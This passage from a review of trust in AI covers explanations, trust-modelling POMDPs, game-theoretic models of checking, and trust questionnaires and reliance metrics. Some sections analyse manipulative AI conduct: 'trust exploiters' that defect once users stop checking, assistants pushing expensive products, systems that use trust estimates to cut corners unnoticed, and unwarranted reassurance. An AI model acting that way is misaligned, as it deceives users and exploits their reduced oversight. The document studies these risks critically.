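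Fok and Weld listed 29 results from earlier experiments and asked whether people who had the AI's help and its explanations did better than either people or the AI alone. People with explanations did better in all five cases where the explanation allowed verification. In 21 of the other 24 they did not, and in the remaining three, people with the AI's help also did better than either alone without explanations. The pattern is impressive, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known. Some of these decisions were difficult because Fok and Weld describe verification as a matter of degree.

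The same type of explanation can let a reader verify an AI's answer in one task but not in another. If an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that states this, the reader can see that the answer is right. If it labels a film review as positive and highlights some words of praise, the reader still has to read the rest, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

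Small changes to a task also affect how much an explanation helps. A highlighted path shows that a maze has a way out, but a path that runs through a wall doesn't show that the maze has no way out. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, one highlighted path helps little because the user would need to see the shortest path to each exit.

For a single decision, Fok and Weld consider verifiability more important than faithfulness. If the highlighted path is valid, it doesn't matter whether the AI found the exit that way. But loan decisions are among the hardest to verify, because nothing in an application can prove that the applicant will repay. The officer can check individual claims, such as the size of the applicant's debts, but the recommendation is still a prediction.

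Guo, Ustun and Hullman reject the claim that explanations must allow verification. They argue that information can improve decisions without revealing the right answer, for example by showing people when to rely on their own knowledge. If Officer A learned that the model does badly on self-employed applicants, she could go from 66 right decisions to 76 without verifying any recommendation. Fok and Weld accept that knowing where an AI tends to fail can improve decisions, but they doubt that explanations of individual outputs often add to this knowledge. The two positions are therefore closer than they seem. Verification is the surest way for an explanation to help, but revealing a pattern in the errors can also help.

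### What a theory of choice leaves out

Treating reliance as a choice lets us measure how good people's decisions are and what an explanation is worth, but it tells us less about why they rely. Two officers may follow the model on exactly the same applications, one because she understands its strengths and the other because her manager counts how often she overrides it. Their reliance loss and discrimination loss are the same, but they will probably behave differently from each other if the manager stops counting or the model gets worse. Asking what caused the trust, as Jacovi and colleagues do, would distinguish the two officers.

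Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to keep trust from affecting the results of their maze experiments, for instance by not telling participants how accurate the AI was, so the experiments cannot show how trust and effort interact. In the formula for checking, trust would presumably affect p, the officer's estimate of how often the model is wrong. But an officer who felt loyal to the model or afraid of it might not check even when her estimate gave her reason to.

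Payoffs also leave out betrayal. Suppose a bank loses 100 on a bad loan because the model made an unlucky prediction, and another 100 because the developer hid a fault. The losses are the same, but only the second would make the bank's managers feel betrayed, in Baier's sense, and they might stop using the developer's products even if those were still the best available. A theory of choice could treat the hidden fault as evidence about the future, but the managers would resent what the developer has already done.

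The most serious omission is disagreement about values. To calculate any of these quantities, a researcher needs a right answer for each case and a payoff for each decision. *Explanations are a Means to an End* offers a partial solution when the payoffs are unclear. It compares explanations under many possible weightings of the two kinds of error, and ranks one above another only if it is at least as good under all of them. Often neither explanation will meet that standard. For example, one may help loan officers spot applicants who will default, while another may help them spot good applicants whom the model refused. A cautious lender would prefer the first, but a lender set up to serve people whom other banks reject would prefer the second.

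That method covers disagreement about how bad each error is, but not about what counts as an error. If a bank and a regulator disagree about what it means to treat two groups equally, they have no agreed right answer for scoring the officer's decisions. Fok and Weld note that judgements about ethics or taste have no demonstrably correct answer, and Vasconcelos and colleagues do not know whether their account applies to such tasks.

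An applicant may also want to know why the bank refused him, even if he can do nothing about it. A theory of choice can count the explanation as a benefit if it helps him appeal or improve his next application. But if he only thinks the bank owes him a reason, the explanation has no value in the theory, because it changes no decision.

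## How trust changes over repeated use

Some formal models describe how trust changes from one decision to the next and how explanations affect the change, whereas a theory of choice treats each decision separately. If a loan officer who uses the same credit model every day follows a recommendation and the borrower misses his first payment, she will probably check the next recommendation more carefully. The models treat trust either as a state of mind that the AI estimates from the user's behaviour or as a habit of checking less often.

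### Trust as a hidden state

*Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) models a person who receives recommendations from a machine that cannot observe her trust. It uses a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard method for choosing actions when part of the situation is hidden. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the latest action.

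| Part of the model | What it represents | In Akash and colleagues' version |
|---|---|---|
| States | What the machine cannot observe | Trust (low or high) and workload (low or high) |
| Actions | What the person experiences | The recommendation, whether the last one was right, and how much information comes with it |
| Observations | What the machine can observe | Whether she complies, and how long she takes |
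| Transition probabilities | How states change | For example, the chance that extra information moves her from low to high trust |
| Emission probabilities | How states show in behaviour | For example, the chance that she complies when her trust is high |
| Reward | What the machine tries to maximise | Good decisions, made quickly |

The machine controls only how much information it shows, which Akash and colleagues call transparency. They include workload because extra information takes effort to read. To keep the model small, they assume that trust affects only compliance, that workload affects only response time, and that the same probabilities describe everyone.

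The machine keeps a running estimate of the probability that the user's trust is high. It uses Bayes' rule, as a user might when judging an AI from its explanations. In an invented example, the estimate starts at 0.5, and users comply 90% of the time when their trust is high and 40% when it is low. If the user complies, the estimate becomes:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.692

The machine then shows an explanation. Suppose such explanations keep 90% of high-trust users where they are and move 30% of low-trust users up. The estimate becomes:

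0.692 × 0.9 + 0.308 × 0.3 = 0.715

If the user rejects the next recommendation, it falls to 0.295.

If the machine kept showing such explanations and received no further information about the user, its estimate would approach 0.75 whatever its starting value. This would happen even if the AI were useless, because the example has no term for how good the AI is. But Akash and colleagues' model includes whether the last recommendation was right, so trust can at least respond to errors.

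Related models add other influences. In *When To Seek Help* (2024), whether a person relies on a robot depends on task complexity as well as hidden trust. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), trust also depends on how the robot responds after a failure. If the person makes the delivery herself, the model records no outcome for the robot, so low trust may persist because she doesn't see the robot succeed. *When not to help* (2025) treats the user's engagement and adherence to advice as hidden states and lets an AI choose when to withhold advice.

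All of these models assume that the user is in a definite state even when nobody asks about it. *Modeling the quantum-like dynamics of human reliability ratings in Human-AI interactions* (2025) questions this assumption for judgements of an AI's reliability and uses mathematics from quantum theory to avoid it. For example, an officer may well have no settled opinion of the credit model until she has to form one to answer a questionnaire.

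### What the model found in people's behaviour

Akash and colleagues estimated their probabilities from an online game. In each of three missions, participants searched 15 buildings, half of which on average contained gunmen. Searching in light armour took 3 seconds, plus a 20-second penalty if there were gunmen inside. Searching in heavy armour always took 7 seconds. A robot surveyed each building and recommended light or heavy armour, and 70% of its recommendations were right.

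Each mission used a different level of transparency. At the low level, participants saw only the robot's report and recommendation. The medium level added a bar showing how much danger the robot's sensor had detected, and the high level also added seven thermal images from inside the building. Of the 221 people who finished, Akash and colleagues excluded 25 for very slow responses.

In the fitted model, 87% of participants began with high trust. The effect of transparency depended on people's current state, the recommendation and their last experience. In three of the four combinations of recommendation and last experience, high transparency was the level most likely to move people from high trust to low. Low transparency was usually the least likely to move people from low trust to high. High transparency was also the most likely to keep people's workload high.

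These findings count against the simple claim that more information produces more trust. Akash and colleagues suggest that high transparency helped people calibrate their trust by showing them when a recommendation was faulty. That is plausible, but it depends on how the model defines trust. Its hidden trust state is almost the same as compliance, since people agreed with the robot 97.87% of the time in the high-trust state and disagreed 99.71% of the time in the low-trust state.

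Compliance is an ambiguous sign of trust, as the game shows. The average times below are calculated from the game's rules for a participant who has only the robot's recommendation to go on.

| The robot recommends | Time if she follows it | Time if she rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Light armour | 9 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Heavy armour | 7 seconds | 17 seconds |

Her best strategy is always to wear heavy armour, since light armour is better only if the robot is right more than 80% of the time. She would then reject every recommendation of light armour and follow every recommendation of heavy armour, while her opinion of the robot stayed accurate and unchanged. In the fitted model, her trust would appear to keep falling and recovering. Participants did not know the robot's accuracy, but Akash and colleagues found that they followed recommendations of heavy armour more often, which the researchers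 attribute to caution.

The thermal images cause a similar difficulty. A participant who sees a gunman in one of them will reject a recommendation of light armour, and the model will record low trust even if she still thinks well of the robot. The images are also more evidence about the building than an explanation of the robot's reasoning. The sensor bar is closer to an explanation because it shows how far the reading was from the robot's threshold.

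Akash and colleagues defend compliance as a measure of trust because some studies found that the two correlated strongly, and because a machine cannot keep interrupting people with questionnaires. But people can comply for other reasons. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) describes methods by which robots behave unpredictably to make people comply, which can erode trust. A controller that inferred trust from compliance would then estimate that trust was rising when it was falling.

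### What adapting the transparency achieved

Akash and colleagues used the fitted model to choose the transparency for each building. The machine maximised a weighted sum, where ζ is the weight on good decisions:

reward = ζ × (decision reward) + (1 − ζ) × (speed reward)

Both rewards are negative and measured in seconds lost. When ζ was 0.50, the machine never chose high transparency, because participants took so long to study the images. At 0.91 and 0.95, it chose high transparency when it estimated that trust was almost certainly high, to stop people from following the robot too readily.

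Two further experiments, with 100 and 97 participants after exclusions, compared these adaptive policies with fixed levels of transparency. People made the best decisions with fixed high transparency and faster decisions with the lower levels. The adaptive policies fell between high and low transparency on both decision quality and speed. With ζ at 0.91, people made better decisions than with fixed medium transparency but took longer.

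The adaptive system therefore lets a designer choose a compromise between accuracy and speed, but it is less clear that estimating trust made the compromise possible. The experiments did not include a machine that switched at random between high and low transparency, which would probably also produce results between those of constant high and constant low transparency.

The reward is also limited because it assumes that a person in a given state of trust is equally likely to follow a right recommendation and a wrong one. In Guo and colleagues' terms, the controller can adjust how often people rely on the robot, but it cannot represent whether they rely on it in the right cases. The thermal images probably helped people do that, so the model may undervalue them.

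### Trust as checking less often

In *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, Han, Perret and Powers (2020) avoid the problem of hidden trust by defining trust as behaviour. A user trusts an AI if she checks it less often after it has behaved well. This is close to the view of trust as anti-monitoring. Unlike Ferrario and Loi, they ask when this habit would survive in competition with other habits.

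One formal model represents repeated use as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by defecting in any single round, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A shopping assistant cooperates by recommending products that suit the customer and defects by pushing expensive ones. The customer cooperates by continuing to use the assistant. Each side earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one side defects, it earns 2 and the other loses 1.

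Five strategies compete in a simulated population whose members tend to copy whoever does better:

- Some players always cooperate, and others always defect.
- Tit-for-tat players copy their partner's last move, which they have to check in every round.
- Trusting cooperators begin with tit-for-tat. Once their partner's cooperative moves outnumber its defections by three, they cooperate without checking most of the time. If a check reveals a defection, they go back to tit-for-tat.
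- Trust exploiters cooperate until they have earned trust, then defect.

Every check has a cost, ε. If an interaction lasts r rounds, the threshold is θ and a trusting cooperator then checks with probability p, her average checking cost per round with a cooperative partner is:

ε[θ + p(r − θ)] / r

The table applies the model's formulas with 50 rounds, a threshold of three and a cost of 0.25 per check.

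| Chance of checking once trust is established | Checking cost per round with a cooperative partner | Rounds lost to a trust exploiter |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 25% | 0.07 | 4 |
| 5% | 0.03 | 18 |

Checking one round in four instead of every round saves about 70% of the effort of checking but exposes the user to three more bad rounds. Checking one in twenty saves little more effort and adds another 14 bad rounds. Consistent with this, Han and colleagues found that trusting cooperators did best when they checked at an intermediate rate.

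With the standard settings, trusting cooperators were the most common type when each check lowered a player's payoff by 0 to about 0.3. Tit-for-tat also did well when checks didn't lower the payoff at all. When checks lowered it a lot, most of the population always defected. Trust also did better in long interactions. In short interactions with very high stakes, trust exploiters took over.

In this model, an explanation matters if it makes checking easier. Han and colleagues recommend making an AI's activities transparent to users or expert auditors so that checking doesn't take too much effort. The effect on trust depends on how hard checking was to begin with. Easier checking makes trust possible where checking had been too hard for anyone to cooperate. But if checking was already easy, removing the remaining effort also removes the advantage of trusting, because the user can check everything.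 Easy checks also don't protect users who rarely make them. Trusting players who hardly ever checked reduced cooperation overall, even when checking took little effort.

Han and colleagues assume that a check always reveals what the other side did. An explanation often doesn't, because it may misrepresent how the system reached its output, or look just as sensible when the output is wrong. An officer who reads such explanations spends effort on checking without getting the protection a check is meant to give.

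*Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) extended the model to other games and to players who make mistakes. Without mistakes, trust helped cooperation most in games where the temptation to defect was large, and least in games where both sides mainly needed to coordinate. With a moderate rate of mistakes, trust helped in every type of game. Two tit-for-tat players stop cooperating after one slip, whereas a trusting player often doesn't notice it. This is an advantage if the slip was a rare accident, but a bank that misses an error may still have made a bad loan.

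### Developers who respond to users' trust

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models users and developers as separate populations, because the developer of a system such as a credit model chooses whether to cooperate, and the system itself does not. Developers can pay extra to build a safe system, or save the money and risk a penalty. Users can adopt the AI every time, never adopt it, or base adoption on what they find when they check.

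Suppose, for illustration, that a developer earns 4 per round from each user over 50 rounds, that safety costs 1 per round, and that the penalty for an unsafe system is 0.5.

| Type of user | Developer's average profit from a safe system | From an unsafe system |
|---|---|---|
| Never checks | 3 | 3.5 |
| Checks every round and leaves if the system is unsafe | 3 | 0.07 |

Users who check make safety profitable for developers. But once every developer builds safe systems, users who never check do slightly better than the others because they avoid the effort of checking. If other users copy them, unsafe systems become profitable again. A penalty of 1.5 would prevent this, because developers of unsafe systems would then earn only 2.5 from users who never check.

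Bashir and colleagues found three long-run outcomes: users reject unsafe AI, widely adopt unsafe AI, or widely adopt safe AI. The third outcome requires penalties larger than the extra cost of safety and checks easy enough for users to make occasionally. On this account, explanations protect users partly by changing what developers find profitable, an effect that an experiment with a fixed AI cannot detect.

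### Explanations that depend on the user's trust

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested whether an AI should change its explanations as a user's trust changes. Participants answered 30 questions each. For each question, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, made a final decision, and learned which answers were right. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

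People with university degrees answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. In most of the experiments, the researchers simulated the AI. One version stated its confidence accurately and was right 71% of the time. An overconfident version, which only the science group saw, was right 64% of the time. Each science condition had 30 participants, and each medical condition had 20 doctors.

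When trust was below 5, the adaptive AI gave a supporting explanation, a few sentences arguing for its answer. When trust was above 8, it gave a counter-explanation with reasons why its answer might be wrong. The table gives the main hypotheses and results. The explanation effects it lists apply to moments of low or high trust when the participant had first disagreed with the AI.

| Hypothesis | Result |
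|---|---|
| Users with higher trust switch to the AI's answer more often | Supported, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.95 |
| Supporting explanations at low trust reduce underreliance | Supported: underreliance fell by 13–31%, and accuracy rose by 10–19% |
| Counter-explanations at high trust reduce overreliance | Supported: overreliance fell by 10–23%, and accuracy rose by 8–20% |
| Using both does better than using either alone | Supported in the two settings tested |
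| A message that the "AI is thinking" helps at low trust | Not supported |
| A forced 10-second pause helps at high trust | Supported |

The correlations describe averages at each level of trust, so they overstate how well a rating predicts one person's next decision. The differences in reliance were still large. Doctors accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% when it was higher.

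Srinivasan and Thomason also predicted that adapting the explanations would work better than always showing them, and it generally did. Doctors who always saw supporting explanations made less accurate decisions than doctors who saw none. In the science task with the accurately confident AI, always showing explanations increased underreliance when trust was low. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people saw so many misleading explanations that they stopped believing them.

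Part of the benefit may have come from waiting, because participants who saw a supporting explanation could not decide until 15 seconds after the AI's advice appeared. The "thinking" message delayed the advice itself, so the experiment doesn't show how a pause after the advice would have affected people with low trust.

A final experiment replaced the simulation with Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, and 30 people took part in each condition.

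| | No adaptation | Adapted explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers rejected at low trust | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong answers accepted at high trust | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Correct final decisions at low or high trust | 58.4% | 67.8% |

These results are the best evidence here that adapting explanations to trust can improve reliance as well as trust. But the adaptation required participants to rate their trust after every question. Srinivasan and Thomason found that asking for ratings did not change people's reliance. When they tried to infer trust from the AI's record and similar information instead, their estimates correlated only moderately with the ratings (0.25 to 0.51 on new data). None of the methods scored above 0.5 at detecting low or high trust, where 1 means perfect detection.

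The thresholds also don't depend on how much trust the AI deserves. Participants answered 67% of the science questions correctly on their own, slightly more than the overconfident AI did, so many had reason not to trust it much. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that high trust may be fine when an AI is much more accurate than its user, and suggest comparing trust with the AI's actual capability in future work.

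### Raising trust without a reason

Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments*, propose a system that would estimate an emergency worker's trust without asking them. It would first estimate workload, stress and emotions from brain activity, heart rate, eye movements and facial expressions, then infer trust from these. One rule sets trust to "low" if workload is high or emotion is negative. The system would then change the timing, length and detail of its explanations. The proposal is conceptual and includes no user study, and they leave its evaluation to future work.

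The rules would easily mix up stress caused by the AI with stress from other sources. A firefighter in a burning building has a high workload and negative emotions whatever she thinks of her AI. Another rule sets trust to "high" for someone with moderate workload, moderate stress and positive emotions, regardless of how well the AI is performing.

Fernando and colleagues say they aim to increase trust and reduce workload over time. When the AI performs badly, they recommend corrective, fallback or reassuring explanations to recover trust, along with confidence indicators. A correction could help the worker, but reassurance could persuade her to rely on the AI when its recent performance is a good reason not to. Her trust would then rise without becoming warranted, because the AI's capability would not have caused the increase. Fernando and colleagues recognise the danger of miscalibrated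 trust and call for safeguards, such as limits on the complexity and timing of explanations, but a short, well-timed reassurance could still be misleading.

Akash and colleagues' controller is less open to this objection because it is designed for good decisions and speed, and sometimes lowers trust to achieve them. Srinivasan and Thomason likewise judge their explanations by the decisions people make. They also warn against using estimates of trust to manipulate people, and recommend telling users that the AI is modelling their trust.

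Han and colleagues' game shows why that warning matters. They note that a real exploiter would have to use resources to find out when users stop checking, and that users should avoid revealing it. An AI that continuously estimates trust would already have this information. Its developer could use it to warn users who have become careless, or to cut corners when they are least likely to notice.

### Whether the numbers carry over

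The probabilities in a hidden-state model are fitted to particular people doing a particular task. Suppose a bank used Akash and colleagues' fitted figures for officers who comply 90% of the time when their trust is high and 40% when it is low. After one act of compliance, the controller would raise its estimate of the probability that trust is high from 0.5 to 0.997, when the correct figure is 0.692. It would then choose explanations suited to a trusting officer, even though the officer's trust may be low.

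Akash and colleagues say that designers would have to retrain the model with data from each new setting, and they suggest tests in simulators and real workplaces. They also acknowledge that trust and workload may affect each other. Another limitation they acknowledge is that they fitted the model to missions in which transparency stayed fixed, although the controller changed transparency from one building to the next.

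Retraining is harder when the provider updates the language model, because the officer's experience and the bank's data then describe the old version. An officer who checks one output in four would need four outputs on average to catch a bad one, even if every output had become bad and every check were reliable. If only one output in ten were bad, she would need about 40. A bank could reduce this delay by having officers return to checking every output for a while after each update.

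## How trust in AI is measured

Akash and colleagues inferred trust from whether people complied with a robot, while Srinivasan and Thomason asked people to rate their trust. A questionnaire measures a loan officer's attitude to the credit model, while a record of her decisions measures how much she relies on it. Neither measure shows whether the model's capability caused her trust, so that has to be tested separately.

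### Questionnaires

*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications measure trust in AI with questionnaires. Jian, Bisantz and Drury developed the most common one in 2000 for automation in general. Moritz Körber's Trust in Automation questionnaire (2019) measures trust and several influences on it. Robert Hoffman and colleagues proposed a shorter scale for explainable AI in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018). In all three, people rate how much they agree with a series of statements.

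| Questionnaire | Statements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Jian and colleagues | 12 | "The system is dependable"; "I am wary of the system" |
| Körber | 19 | "I can rely on the system"; "The developers are trustworthy" |
| Hoffman and colleagues | 8 | "The outputs of the tool are very predictable"; "I am wary of the tool" |

Some of these statements measure trust poorly. Jian and colleagues include a statement about familiarity with the system, but an officer can be familiar with a bad model. Hoffman and colleagues ask whether the user can count on the tool "to be correct all the time". An officer with perfectly calibrated trust in an 80% accurate model should disagree, which lowers her trust score.

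Only two of the 19 statements in Körber's questionnaire concern trust directly, and several others cover whether the user understood what the system was doing. If a researcher averages all 19, an explanation that makes people feel better informed will raise the score even if they trust the system no more than before. Researchers studying explanations should therefore report the scores for the two trust statements separately.

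Miller points out that even a scale designed for explainable AI does not by itself measure an explanation's effect. Measuring the effect also requires a procedure, such as comparing the ratings of people who saw explanations with those of people who did not.

### Whether trust and distrust are separate

Jian and colleagues' questionnaire has seven positive statements and five negative ones. They found that people who agreed with the positive statements almost always disagreed with the negative ones (correlations of about −0.95), and concluded that trust and distrust are opposite ends of one scale. Many researchers therefore reverse the scores for the negative statements and average all 12.

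Scharowski and colleagues tested this with 1,485 people in the United States. Each person watched a video of a chatbot and a video of an automated car, one performing well and the other badly. The good chatbot answered simple questions correctly, while the bad one claimed, for example, that the sky is brown. The bad car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing. After each video, participants filled in the questionnaire, which used "AI" in place of "system".

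The researchers then used factor analysis, which tests how many underlying attitudes best explain the pattern of answers. A model with one attitude failed all three of their measures of fit. A model with separate attitudes of trust and distrust passed two and came closer on the third, but its error of 0.103 was still well above their limit of 0.06.

Trust and distrust correlated at −0.70, much less strongly than in the original study. This probably still overstates the connection, because everyone saw either a very good AI or a very bad one, which pushed the two scores in opposite directions. The correlation is nearer −0.5 among people who saw the same quality of AI, according to a rough calculation from the published results. Positive feelings were linked to higher trust (0.41) but only weakly to lower distrust (−0.17).

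The wording of the questionnaire could also explain these results. All the distrust statements are negative and all the trust statements are positive, and some people misread negative statements or answer them carelessly. For this reason, some questionnaires about how easy software is to use have appeared to measure two things when they measured only one. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge the problem but argue that there are theoretical reasons to treat trust and distrust as separate attitudes. A better test would add negative statements about trust, such as "I lack confidence in the AI". If answers to these correlated more strongly with answers about confidence than with answers about suspicion, that would be better evidence for two attitudes. The opposite result would make the wording the likelier cause.

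Until someone settles this, reporting separate trust and distrust scores is safer, as Scharowski and colleagues recommend. Suppose an explanation shows the officer that the model performs well for salaried applicants and poorly for self-employed ones. Her trust rises from 4 to 5 out of 7, and her distrust rises from 3 to 4. If the researcher reverses the distrust answers and averages all 12 statements, her score rises only from 4.4 to 4.6, and the explanation seems to have had almost no effect.

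### Scales for machinery and conversational systems

The same study gives some evidence that a questionnaire written for automation can work for chatbots. Average trust was 4.57 out of 7 for the good chatbot and 2.00 for the bad one, and people answered related statements consistently. But mistakes like "the sky is brown" are easy to spot. Language models more often make errors that sound plausible, and the study doesn't show whether trust scores would differ between a chatbot that is right 90% of the time and one that is right 80% of the time. Participants also only watched the chatbot instead of using it.

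A more basic difficulty is that a chatbot does many different things. Scharowski and colleagues describe a user who trusts a chatbot to write poems but checks every scientific reference it gives. She might score high on both trust and distrust, but the scores would not show which task each referred to. On Jacovi and colleagues' account, a researcher should ask about a specific contract, such as whether the user trusts the chatbot to give references that exist.

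However, a questionnaire may no longer measure the same thing once its statements are changed. More than half of publications adapt the questionnaires they use, according to an estimate that Scharowski and colleagues cite, and few check for this problem. Some statements may also change meaning without being reworded. Calling an alarm "deceptive" is a figure of speech, but a language model can write a false account of its own reasoning, so a user might agree that the model is literally deceptive and still find it useful.

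### Agreement, switching and delegation

Researchers who study behaviour usually measure trust by agreement, switching or delegation. Agreement is the share of all decisions in which the person's final answer matches the AI's. Switching is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes their answer to the AI's. Delegation is how often the person hands a case to the AI before seeing what it would do.

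Agreement is the weakest of these measures because people often agree with an AI by coincidence. If an officer and a model each get 80% of applications right, and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) even if she never looks at its recommendations. Measuring switching avoids this problem because it leaves out the cases where they agreed from the start. Delegation is the measure closest to what Ferrario and colleagues mean by trust, since the person accepts the risk without checking the output, but she may also delegate because she is tired or busy.

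When the advice is a number, researchers can measure how far people move towards it. If the officer plans to charge 6% interest, sees the model's suggestion of 10% and settles on 7%, she has moved a quarter of the way, so the weight of the advice is 0.25.

None of these measures accounts for whether the advice was right. In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues proposed two ratios that do, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces their definitions. For both ratios, the person answers first, sees the AI's advice and then answers again.

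relative AI reliance = cases where she adopts correct advice / cases where she was wrong at first and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = cases where she keeps her correct answer / cases where she was right at first and the AI was wrong

The next table applies the ratios to two invented groups of officers who gave the model the same average trust rating. Each group disagreed with the model on 60 applications. The model was right on 40 of these and the officers on the other 20.

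| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust rating | 5 out of 7 | 5 out of 7 |
| Adopted correct advice (relative AI reliance) | 32 of 40 (0.80) | 24 of 40 (0.60) |
| Resisted wrong advice (relative self-reliance) | 8 of 20 (0.40) | 16 of 20 (0.80) |
| Switched to the model's answer | 44 of 60 | 28 of 60 |
| Right in the end | 40 of 60 | 40 of 60 |

Neither a questionnaire nor the number of right decisions would show a difference between the groups. But group A overrelies on the model, accepting 12 of its 20 wrong recommendations, while group B accepts only 4. Group B underrelies on it, rejecting 16 of its 40 correct recommendations. Group B is still better at telling right advice from wrong, because it follows 60% of the right advice and 20% of the wrong, compared with 80% and 60% for group A. Officers who switched to the model's recommendation every time would also have got 40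 cases right, so neither group's judgement improved on the model's in these cases.

### What the ratios leave out

The ratios exclude every case in which the person and the AI agreed at first. These include cases where both were wrong and the AI's agreement may have stopped the person from checking again.

The two ratios also need many decisions. Suppose an officer who is right 75% of the time judges 15 applications with a model that is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. On average, three cases would count towards the first ratio and about two towards the second. One changed answer could move a ratio by a third or a half, so researchers have to combine many people's decisions or give each person a much longer task.

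Asking people for an initial answer may change how they use the advice. Someone who has just committed to an answer may look at the advice more critically, or defend her answer out of pride. At work, an officer usually sees the recommendation together with the application and may never form her own opinion.

Despite these limits, reporting the two ratios separately can reveal effects that one score would hide. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations that included examples adopted correct advice more often than people who saw feature-based explanations, but resisted wrong advice less often than people who saw no explanation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) similarly separates reliance on right advice from reliance on wrong advice. Explanations raised its overall measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage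 points in two comparisons, but there was no sign that they helped people tell right advice from wrong.

### Current practice

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 papers chosen from 729 search results. Accuracy was the most common measure of behaviour, used in 16 papers. Thirteen measured overreliance and only eight measured underreliance. Ten used relative AI reliance and nine used relative self-reliance, so these ratios became common within about two years.

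The studies define appropriate reliance differently. Suppose the officer's first answer is wrong, the model gives the same wrong answer, and she keeps it. Ten of the studies use what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, which compares only the advice with the final decision. Under that view, this would be overreliance. Schemmer and colleagues' ratios exclude the case. Two other studies classify reliance by whether the AI's influence helped or harmed the decision, and this case would count as "detrimental reliance".

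Studies that use the same term may calculate it differently. Group A accepted 12 of 20 wrong recommendations, which gives an overreliance of 60%. Raees and Papangelis's formula instead divides the 12 by all 60 initial disagreements, which gives 20%. Comparing percentages across papers is therefore unsafe without checking what each paper divides by.

The participants and tasks also limit what the studies show. Twenty of the 22 studies recruited laypeople, mostly online, and in about 45% the task did not match the participants' expertise. Seven used a simulated AI. Most studies measured reliance in a single session, so they could not detect the changes over time that Akash and colleagues tried to model.

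### Whether attitude predicts behaviour

People's ratings of an AI are easier to measure than their reliance on it, but they don't predict reliance closely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who gave the AI higher ratings followed its recommendations more often. The correlation was 0.425, so differences in ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the AI. Other influences, such as people's confidence in themselves, accounted for the rest. The much higher correlations in Srinivasan and Thomason's study were for averages, not for individual people.

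Participants who made more use of the evidence behind the AI's advice gave it lower ratings, the opposite of the pattern for its explanations. This fits the view that people who trust less check more, but the correlation could also mean that looking at the evidence lowered participants' opinion.

Scharowski and colleagues suggest testing whether high distrust predicts reliance better than low trust does. The test seems worthwhile because suspicion gives people a reason to check, whereas people with low trust may just have no opinion yet.

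### Testing whether trust is warranted

Trust is warranted, in Jacovi and colleagues' sense, if the AI's trustworthiness caused it. A single rating cannot show this, however high it is. Jacovi and colleagues therefore propose an experiment with three steps:

1. Measure people's trust in the AI.
2. Change how trustworthy the AI really is, for example by damaging it, improving its predictions or replacing it with one that is always right.
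3. Measure their trust again.

The more users' trust changes when the researcher changes the AI, the more warranted that trust is. The researcher has to keep the interface the same, since users might otherwise be responding to its appearance. A second group whose AI stays the same would also help, because ratings can drift as people get used to a system or tire of the task.

Applying the test to explanations can reveal what an ordinary comparison of ratings would miss. In the invented results below, separate groups rate the same credit model before and after researchers damage it.

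| | Rating of the good model | Rating of the damaged model | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 5.0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Reassuring explanation | 5.8 | 5.3 | 0.5 |
| Revealing explanation | 5.2 | 3.2 | 2.0 |

The reassuring explanation raises trust by the same amount whether the model is good or bad, so the extra trust is unwarranted. The revealing explanation hardly raises trust in the good model, but it makes people much more responsive to the damage. A researcher who tested only the good model would still prefer the reassuring explanation, because it raises trust in that model more.

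If trust does not fall, people may have had no chance to notice the change. A loan officer who sees only the model's recommendations, and never learns which loans went bad, has little evidence that the model got worse. The experiment would correctly show that her trust does not depend on the model's quality, but the cause would be the information the bank gives her, not her judgement. The test also reveals little about whether her trust was at the right level to begin with.

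The videos in Scharowski and colleagues' study come close to this test. Average trust was 2.57 points lower for the bad chatbot than for the good one, and 2.04 points lower for the bad car. Different people rated the good and bad versions of each system. The study included no explanations, and it shows only that trust ratings change when the difference in quality is very large.

Researchers can also reverse the test by keeping the AI the same and changing something that doesn't affect its quality. If trust changes, the part that changed is unwarranted. Eiband and colleagues did this in their experiment with empty explanations. Jacovi and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists placed unwarranted trust in models despite knowing some of the mathematics behind them. Jacovi and colleagues wrote in 2021 that methods for testing whether trust is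 warranted were underdeveloped, and none of the measures that Raees and Papangelis listed five years later tests this directly.

### Predicting what the AI will do

Researchers also measure simulatability, which is how well a user can predict an AI's outputs. They ask people to predict the AI's answers in new cases and count the correct predictions. If people predict better after seeing explanations, they have probably learned something from them about how the AI behaves. The comparison is necessary because people can score well without understanding the AI. For example, if a credit model approves 80% of applicants, someone who always predicts "approve" will be right 80% of the time.

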